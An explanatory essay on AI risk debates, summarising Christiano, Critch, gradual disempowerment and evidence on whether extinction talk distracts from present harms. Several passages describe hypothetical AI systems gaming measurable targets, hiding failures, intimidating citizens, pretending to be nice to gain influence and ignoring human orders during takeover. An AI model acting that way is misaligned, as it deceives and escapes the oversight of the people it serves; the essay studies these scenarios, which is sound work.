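In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that the usual picture of AI catastrophe, a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise, is probably wrong. He gives the example of a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to choose Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because there is no quick result to measure. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Machine learning can test a huge number of strategies against a score, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between getting what people can measure and getting what they want.

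Suppose a city lets an AI system run its police department and judges the system by the number of complaints. Spending a million dollars on extra patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and 80 complaints. Spending the same amount on making the complaint form more tedious would prevent 300 complaints but no burglaries, so the system chooses the form. It has done what the city asked, and the mayor sees complaints fall. Christiano thinks automated police would eventually hide their failures and intimidate citizens for the same reason. He also thinks companies would make their profits by manipulating customers, and advisers would make investors feel they had improved the world without helping them do so.

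Christiano calls this gradual loss of control "going out with a whimper." At first people would notice these problems and choose better measures, which he thinks would work for a while. But as the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to find the problems, and that AI would also have learned to pursue something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since much of the trouble would look like ordinary corporate lobbying.

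Hardly any of these steps would surprise a critic of AI doom. Officials already pursue bad targets, and other people sometimes stop them, as an Australian court did with Robodebt after about four years. The disputed step is the one after which nobody can correct the mistake. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Although the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody can read, no program can check whether a police department is doing its job.

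### From a whimper to a bang

In the rest of the essay, Christiano describes how the slow decline could end suddenly. Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth tend to expand their influence. Unless someone suppresses them, they can dominate the system around them simply because they grow and others don't.

Training could unintentionally produce AI systems that seek influence. Developers search through many ways of behaving and keep those that score well. An AI that seeks influence will score well because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence, so they can't tell from the score whether it only wants to help. A badly designed test of whether an AI seems nice may reward AIs that are better at pretending to be nice. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect them is that many different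 goals could lead an AI to seek influence. But developers modify their systems gradually, and a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to gain from pretending.

For years the influence-seeking systems would provide useful services and sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with the money it handled. But if people dealt well with these failures, they might never get a warning large enough to justify an expensive response. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on so many automated systems that they couldn't recover if the systems failed together. From then on, good behavior would no longer be the best way for the systems to keep their influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off the first failures, and other systems would then face conditions their training hadn't covered.

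This resembles the cascades that Perrow studied, but Christiano thinks it would be harder to recover from. Traders could return to the market after the flash crash, whereas people would still face powerful systems that sought influence and were too sophisticated to remove. He also describes a nonviolent version, in which an automated army ignores its generals' order and the generals then find that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

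So a story that starts with a problem as mundane as bad statistics ends with robot soldiers like those in films. One commenter on Christiano's post complained that his wording hid this ending. Dylan Matthews had summarized the post for Vox as a story of human irrelevance in which people don't necessarily go extinct. The commenter pointed out that by then every army worth anything would consist of robots, so a conflict with AI would mean a military defeat for humans. The danger changes from mundane to dramatic partway through, and the best time to prevent it would be while it still looked mundane.

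Zador and LeCun argue that machines lack ambition. That is an objection to the sudden ending but not to the slow decline, because the police system in the example has no goal beyond reducing complaints. Christiano assumed fairly gradual progress, and wrote that if AI advanced fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype.

### Harm without a culprit

People who investigate a disaster usually look for someone who misused the technology or a machine that malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this approach finds only the last of a series of causes. They use the term structural risk for harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people compete. Some historians think European railways helped cause the First World War in this way, even though the trains worked as intended. The timetables interlocked,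 so each government had to mobilize its whole army quickly or not at all, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

Some dangers from AI would remain even if one person behaved differently. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the car to stop, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A more careful engineer might have left the brake on, but the company would still have had reasons to overrule him.

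In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competitive pressure could lead to human extinction. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and soon it does most of the managing. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that needs no human workers. They sell people wonderful goods very cheaply. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

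Critch tells the story several times with different details. The software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In one the companies abandon human banks, and in another the banks automate to keep up. The ending is always the same, because companies keep gaining an advantage over competitors by removing people from the process. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Making one company's AI safer might therefore achieve little unless its competitors also face less pressure.

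The courts that Gebru relies on would have trouble here because, as Critch notes, American competition law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, who in his story are getting free or cheap goods. But the story requires governments to fail at every stage. Some governments in it pass strict rules, then loosen them when they see other countries' economies boom. Real governments have sometimes resisted that temptation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

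### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state together. They think these systems have served human interests fairly reliably only because they couldn't run without human participation. Laws and good intentions helped, but people could also withhold that participation.

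A company needs workers, so it has to pay them, and it needs customers who have earned money somewhere. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Culture depends on people too. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade having children, once had thousands of members and now have only a few. Ideas that harm the people who hold them have usually had trouble spreading for long, because those people do the work that keeps a society going.

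AI could remove each of these needs:

| | What it has needed from people | What AI could provide instead | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Labor, management and trade between automated companies | Wages and the power to strike |
| State | Taxes, administration and soldiers | Taxable profits, automated offices and automated policing | The power to refuse |
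| Culture | Writers, teachers, friends and audiences | Stories, lessons and companionship | Much of their say over which ideas spread |

In this account, a manager replaces a worker with a machine because it is cheaper, and a voter takes political advice from a chatbot because it is well informed. People who refuse to rely on AI in these ways lose out to those who do. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power or any sudden jump in ability.

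Normally, people can use one institution to correct another. When factory owners mistreated workers in the 19th century, the workers and their allies formed unions, wrote newspaper articles and eventually won labor laws. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken all of these ways of correcting institutions at once. Suppose voters want to limit how many jobs a company may automate. Companies that grew rich by automating can spend more on lobbying against the limit. AI produces much of what the voters read, and some of it makes the limit seem backward. The government depends on the companies' taxes and hesitates to offend them. If the limit fails for these reasons, the companies automate more, which makes the next limit harder to pass.

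*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and made politics more radical. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were. An algorithm that sorts what people write is also only a weak precedent for AI that does most of the writing.

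Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend won't be enough, because those designers mostly work for the companies and governments that are under pressure to replace people. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think the process could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of land, food and energy that more competitive machines could use for something else.

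### A government that lives off AI companies

A hypothetical country shows how the incentives could change. Its workers earn a total of $500 billion a year, which the government taxes at 30 percent. Then AI replaces most of them, and total wages fall to $50 billion. Five AI companies of equal size together make $600 billion in profit, which the government taxes at the same rate.

| | Before | After |
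|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | $150 billion | $195 billion |
| Revenue lost in a one-month general strike | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Revenue lost if one AI company leaves | None | $36 billion |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by 10 percent | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the better schools cost $10 billion a year, they would once have paid for themselves, but now they would lose $8.5 billion a year. The government is richer than before and could easily afford them, but it no longer gains by educating anyone. The finance minister also has much more to fear from one company that threatens to move abroad than from a strike by the entire workforce.

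Governments have reasons besides revenue to look after their citizens. Retired people earn no wages, yet democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes is frightening only if their votes also lose power, for instance because politicians learn to manage public opinion with AI, or because a leader can ignore an election without needing soldiers and officials to go along with him.

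Countries that live off oil provide a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares future AI revenue to oil income in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people there live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. But Saudis can't vote their king out, so their country is a better example of people living comfortably without much influence than of people the state leaves in poverty. The paper proposes that governments tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, while they still have a reason to.

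Norway also has a lot of oil, and *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that the country invests the state's oil revenue in a fund for long-run public benefit. So oil doesn't have to make a government ignore its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil in 1969, and it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. A country that automated nearly everything might not have been a stable democracy beforehand, and it might not need its people to work or pay taxes.

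### AI bureaucrats

The most popular version of this idea comes from Yuval Noah Harari. In his 2024 interview with Gardels, he imagines dropping the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States into the savannah, where she would be weaker than any lion. Inside the American legal system, she is more powerful than all the world's lions because she knows how to use that system. In his view, an AI that joins a bank or an army gets the same advantage. It can use institutions that already exist, so it doesn't have to mine metal and build robots, as films suggest.

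Harari thinks *The Terminator* has made people complacent, because they see no robot rebellion and conclude that all is well. He also doubts technology companies' promises to pull the plug if anything goes wrong. Coal and oil companies could have said the same about pollution a century ago, he says, but nobody can pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution.

He also called the AIs of that time "idiots" outside their narrow fields, a description that is now out of date. By 2026 leading models could write software, prove theorems and break into computers. This strengthens his case, since a more versatile AI can do more of an institution's work. But the lawyer's power comes from rules that other people made and can change, which is the weak point in his case. A legislature could still limit what AI may decide, unless the legislators had come to rely on AI themselves.

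CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea of gradual disempowerment to a mass audience on October 19, 2026, and quoted one researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem."

### The owners might keep control

Tom Davidson, a researcher who takes AI takeover seriously, made the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, the income from everything they produce goes to their human owners as profit, rent or interest. If they did earn money, people could tax more than half of it. The owners could use their wealth to pay for culture that suits them. If AI made some people addicted or foolish, others would see them doing badly and copy the people who were flourishing.

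Davidson finds it hardest to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control. If their AI is honest, it will warn them about what is happening, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, they can more easily make agreements and keep them. Davidson can imagine futures in which everyone loses power even though AI does what people intend, but he guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

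Supporters of the original argument replied that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses his savings will probably still eat if he can work, but he may not if he lived entirely off investments. And consumers can't easily influence culture through what they buy if culture shaped what they want.

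The royal example supports both sides. It shows that an office can outlast its power. But English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Later monarchs knew this history and gave way more peacefully. If powerful people today saw that they were losing influence, many of them would also fight to keep it.

Taxing AI may also be harder than Davidson expects, at least for a country that imports it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates a country where a foreign company owns the AI. In the long run, the ordinary corporate tax collected almost nothing because the profits had moved abroad. A tax on robots fell on the physical machines, which earned little. A levy on digital services raised the most revenue. When the government took no effective action, the foreign company reinvested its profits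 and gradually bought the country's other capital. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a country could choose a tax that sounds right and still lose ownership of its economy.

Even if Davidson is right, most people could end up with no power. He accepts that economic forces push toward a few owners and officials controlling nearly everything, and he thinks this could happen without any of them plotting to seize power. A permanent oligarchy would fit Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe about as well as rule by machines would. Gebru and other critics of the AI companies already warn about this outcome, though they usually count it among the mundane risks. The two camps would still disagree about how far the concentration of power could go, but they would have good reason to support some of the same laws.

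Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He compares leaving big decisions to people, who are often selfish and incompetent, with leaving them to a 10-year-old. If AI were wiser than us and truly on our side, he thinks that refusing to give it control could be a grave mistake. Some people in the industry seem to agree, or at least to have given up on anything better. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He told her this was not his preferred outcome but was "much better" than everyone dying. His remark weakens the assumption that everyone in a position to resist would want to. A single anonymous remark can't show how common the view is, though Teslo says she has often met it in San Francisco.

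### Would people let it happen?

Davidson thinks a gradual danger is less urgent than a sudden one because people can study it as it develops and use AI to help them respond. The philosopher Jedlička makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their accounts all make things worse, but in real societies some feedback counteracts the harm. If millions of people lose their jobs to automation, they may elect a government that restricts it, which slows automation down.

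Jedlička also thinks the expectation of superintelligence might cause strikes, bans or conflict between countries years before anyone builds it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". In the same way, a rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. There was some evidence for his view in the autumn of 2026, when people across the political spectrum were already uniting against data centers.

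He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they doubt it. But he is right that they say more about the forces that weaken people than about how people fight back. In the invented country, timing seems to matter most. Its workers can threaten the government with a loss of $12.5 billion a month before automation but only a tenth of that afterwards, so they would have to resist while the change still seemed harmless. Slow adoption would give them more time, but it would also make the danger easier to ignore. Resistance might also end badly, for example if it led to a war between countries that had banned AI and countries that hadn't, and the ones with automated armies won.

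People also have to dislike what is happening before they will resist it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to measure whether one person's reliance on an AI adviser has cost him control:

Disempowerment = what he could have achieved alone − what he can expect to achieve now

Both terms in the formula refer to the goals the person had at the beginning. Suppose he could have reached 80 percent of those goals on his own. If he can expect to reach only 60 percent after years of taking the AI's advice, he has lost 20 points. If the advice is good and he can expect to reach 95 percent, the loss is minus 15 points, which is a gain. The model doesn't cover an adviser that changes what he wants. That case matters most for culture, because he might then be satisfied with the result.

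In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in practice. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs about reality, make moral judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at a rate of one in a thousand, 100 million conversations a day would include 100,000 such cases.

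Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me." In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common. The cause is unknown, but the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely see what people did after a conversation. They also studied individuals, and someone who lets a chatbot write his love letters can still vote. But they suggest how individual reliance on AI could contribute to a wider loss of control. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If teams that leave most of the judgment to AI outperform the others, a growing share of important work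 may no longer reflect the values of anyone on the team.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk. AI companies use this kind of approval to train their models, so they may be teaching the models to take over more of people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to let someone else decide.

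## Whether the two kinds of risk compete for attention, money and law

The claim that talk of dramatic AI risks distracts from mundane ones is easier to test than most of the case for dismissing dramatic risks. Researchers can ask people what worries them, add up grants and read laws, but they have no past AI takeovers from which to estimate how likely one is. Many critics made the distraction claim in 2023, but few offered evidence for it. Those who replied that people can worry about both kinds of risk offered little evidence either.

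Whether the two kinds of risk compete for attention may depend on whose attention it is. A newspaper reader can worry about both deepfakes and extinction on the same morning, but a minister with one hour for AI has to choose between them.

### What headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read only about AI's immediate harms or only about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in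 the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the distraction claim is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
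|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
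| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would look significant by luck at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this result, and its participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones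 whatever they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about attention, because someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten and then read only about extinction. Participants also saw five headlines once, so the study can't show what years of coverage do. And the critics worry mostly about legislators, donors and editors, whose time and money are limited in a way that survey ratings aren't.

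People who study AI risk don't seem to have settled on one danger, even when they have to choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, then the centralization of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent.

### Laws and grants

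Late in 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs that concern about existential risk had distracted from AI's present harms. He examined policy, internet searches, the followings of prominent critics, charitable funding and the history of environmentalism. He says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk, and he considered none of the evidence conclusive on its own.

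His main example from policy was the executive order on AI that President Biden issued that October, five months after the extinction statement. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. He took this as evidence that fear of extinction had not pushed ordinary harms aside. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that same month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and "legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

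The British AI safety summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Grunewald thought an international summit would naturally focus on global dangers, just as environmental summits discuss the climate more than litter. The organizers gave a similar explanation. But algorithms that misjudge welfare claims or job applications are also in use in many countries, so their reasoning justifies only part of the imbalance.

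Policy since then has mostly not followed the pattern the distraction claim predicts. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it both the measures against bias and the safety reporting for powerful models. That same year, California's legislature passed laws on both kinds of risk. One, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The other, which he signed two weeks later, requires companies to have a procedure for users who tell a companion chatbot they are thinking of suicide.

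The clearest case on the other side is again British. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with a limited staff dropped a mundane risk to work on more dramatic ones. But the new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. The government wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and may have found bias an awkward subject regardless of its views on extinction.

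Grunewald also checked whether organizations that work on present harms had trouble raising money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these figures may not reflect a slower shift of money. However, in October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, announced that they would spend $500 million over five years to give the public more say in how AI develops.

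The two kinds of risk also mostly have different donors. Open Philanthropy, for many years the largest funder of work on existential risk from AI, offered $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. If it had lost interest in misalignment, it would more likely have given the money to its other causes, such as pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare, than to the Algorithmic Justice League.

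AI researchers and companies seem to have put more work into present harms than into catastrophic risks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also cites Microsoft's report of more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, and estimates that all companies together employed about 125 researchers on existential risk or alignment. The AI Futures Project is a party to this dispute, its estimate rests on a projection from 2022, and all the numbers are probably out of date.

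Companies have cut teams working on both kinds of risk. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team it had created to align superintelligence, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Both teams lost out to the business of building and selling AI rather than to work on the other kind of risk.

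### Searches, followers and air pollution

The rest of Grunewald's evidence is harder to interpret. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the spring of 2023, and so did searches for several critics and their organizations. He tried to estimate how much searches about existential risk affected searches for other subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most subjects, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

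These estimates are correct only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald admits that something probably did. "Copyright" is also a poor search term for this purpose, since people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI. On Twitter, Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all suddenly gained followers around the time of the extinction warnings or just after, perhaps because journalists wanted somebody to answer Geoffrey Hinton.

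More generally, counts of articles are hard to interpret when interest in the whole subject is growing. Suppose that newspapers published 100 articles about the dangers of AI before ChatGPT, 10 of them about extinction, and 300 afterwards, 100 of them about extinction. Articles about present harms would have more than doubled, from 90 to 200, but fallen from 90 percent of the coverage to 67 percent. Critics can cite the falling share, and their opponents the rising total. To settle the matter, we would need to know how many articles on present harms would have appeared if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the counts don't show that.

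People who worry about AI extinction sometimes compare themselves to environmentalists, pointing out that nobody accuses climate scientists of distracting the public from dying birds. Grunewald isn't sure the comparison helps them, because air pollution might get more attention if climate change got less. Air pollution contributes to about one death in ten worldwide. That share has fallen over the past three decades, but it might have fallen faster without the climate debate.

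### A gap between research and official agendas

The best academic statement of the opposing view is *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), by Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They think official discussions of AI have a "visibility gap", in which governments pay attention to speculative catastrophes and overlook harms that researchers have already documented. They blame Britain's summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI, for narrowing safety to technical questions and global catastrophe.

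To show what these talks were missing, they reviewed 167 papers, published up to October 2023, on the risks and harms of large AI models. They sorted these into 14 categories at three levels: harms to individuals, to society, and to the biosphere, for example through mining and the electricity that data centers use. A large share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

The review shows convincingly that researchers had plenty to tell governments. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted and sorted the academic papers and not the official documents, so the review measures only one side of the gap between the two. The declaration that governments signed at the British summit does mention bias, privacy and fairness, and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to address. Mentioning a subject takes little effort, though,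 and the summit's timetable suggests that these subjects came second.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and terrorist content. It added that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The article itself objects that both sides serve people in poorer countries badly, since neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms is based on their situation.

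If existential risk did get more attention than present harms on official agendas in 2023, that had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. The French hosts gave much of the program to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and existential risk had a minor place. The shift didn't lead to a burst of new laws against present harms, and at the same summit Vice President JD Vance complained of hand-wringing about safety.

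### The argument set out in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction claim into a formal argument so that they could examine each part of it:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
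   - It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both of them. (One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause.)

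They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. They also accept that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, as they are in debates about many other industries. Tobacco and energy executives, for example, gained their influence without warning of extinction, and usually played down the dangers of their products.

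On framing, they point out that companies react quickly to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. According to whistleblowers, OpenAI used contracts to keep its employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which seems inconsistent with wanting everyone to talk about danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

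Swoboda and colleagues find the second premise no stronger. More investment could pay for work on both kinds of danger, and rules for today's systems may also make later ones safer. They do allow for some conflict, since a company might spend its time removing biased and abusive text from its training data, which some people worried about misaligned superintelligence would consider useless for preventing it.

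Swoboda and colleagues' criticism is fair to the argument as they wrote it, but a critic could defend a narrower version. The first premise lists four effects, and one might be enough. If executives used talk of future dangers to delay a privacy law, they would distract legislators from a present harm even if nobody invested an extra dollar. Swoboda and colleagues mostly show that nobody has proved such an effect, not that it doesn't happen. Their verdict on the second premise also relies on Grunewald's data, so it isn't independent of his.

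### A quarrel about standing

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, doubts that limited attention is what the critics have in mind. He points out that nobody says talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption. A newspaper that does well with one story about the police will probably want another, and the space will come from stories about real estate or weight-loss drugs. Yet it sounds natural for someone on the American left to say that sending troops against drug cartels distracts from treating addiction.

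Byrnes thinks the difference lies in who supports each cause. People who campaign against police incompetence usually campaign against police corruption too, whereas those who want to fight drug cartels and those who want to treat addicts tend to disagree about nearly everything. Similarly, when a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Timnit Gebru was wrong. Such action raises the standing of the people who warned about extinction, so officials listen to them on other subjects too, and lowers the standing of their critics. Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone consciously reasons this way.

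This explains why the claim is so common in AI and so rare elsewhere, and why figures on grants and search traffic have persuaded so few people. But a reader of Byrnes's essay suggested a simpler explanation. If every journalist suddenly began asking whether demons had possessed the police, a campaigner against police corruption would call the demons a distraction because she doesn't believe in them, even if she had no interest in anyone's status. When people like Gebru, who consider superintelligence a fantasy, call it a distraction, they may mean little more than that it isn't real.

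Standing also has practical effects, so the critics have reason to care about it. Nature's 2023 editorial complained that a small, uniform group dominated the discussion. If a minister gives eight of a committee's ten seats to people who build or test the most powerful models, the committee will probably know a lot about misalignment and little about how a welfare office uses software. The two kinds of risk do compete for attention there, because the seats are limited. The minister could solve much of the problem by appointing different members, without deciding which danger is greater.

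### Rules that serve both causes

Many laws would help against both kinds of danger, and people who disagree about superintelligence often want the same ones. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to become far more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor do, notes that both sides favor transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. It describes the two as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

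| Remedy | A biased hospital program | A dangerous new model | Where the aims may conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Patients can claim compensation | Deters careless release, but not in proportion to the largest disasters | Rarely |
| Independent audits | Auditors compare risk scores with medical records | Auditors test whether the model helps people make weapons or resists shutdown | Auditors' time and skills |
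| Incident reports | Show that an error keeps recurring | Show early signs of a dangerous ability | Rarely |
| Limits on access | Little use | Keep the model from criminals for a while | Outsiders can't study the model, and its owner gains power |

Even where both kinds of risk call for the same remedy, such as audits, the details differ. An auditor who can tell whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen may know nothing about hospital billing. A law that requires audits can still leave one group of victims unprotected, depending on which systems it covers.

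Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act shows how this could happen, because it provides for independent evaluation of only the most advanced AI systems. The program that ranked hospital patients and Australia's Robodebt scheme would be far from qualifying. People harmed by such programs might benefit from the bill if it made the chatbots on their phones safer. It would hurt them only if Congress treated it as a complete law on AI, or if politicians gave up state laws against biased software in exchange for it.

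The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of risk. The first draft, in 2021, focused on mundane risks, with strict rules for software that makes decisions about jobs, credit, schooling or policing. It had no specific rules for models like GPT-4. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models that might pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

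While legislators were adding rules for powerful models, they also expanded the law's list of banned practices from four in the draft to eight in the final text. The final list includes most software that claims to read the emotions of workers or pupils. This is the best evidence that a legislature can address extreme risks without abandoning work on present harms, because the same people worked on both in the same bill.

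Enforcement has been less even. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, so the people harmed by biased software would wait longest for protection. Companies had lobbied hard for relief. The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready, and did not argue that extinction was more urgent.

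### Resilience or restriction

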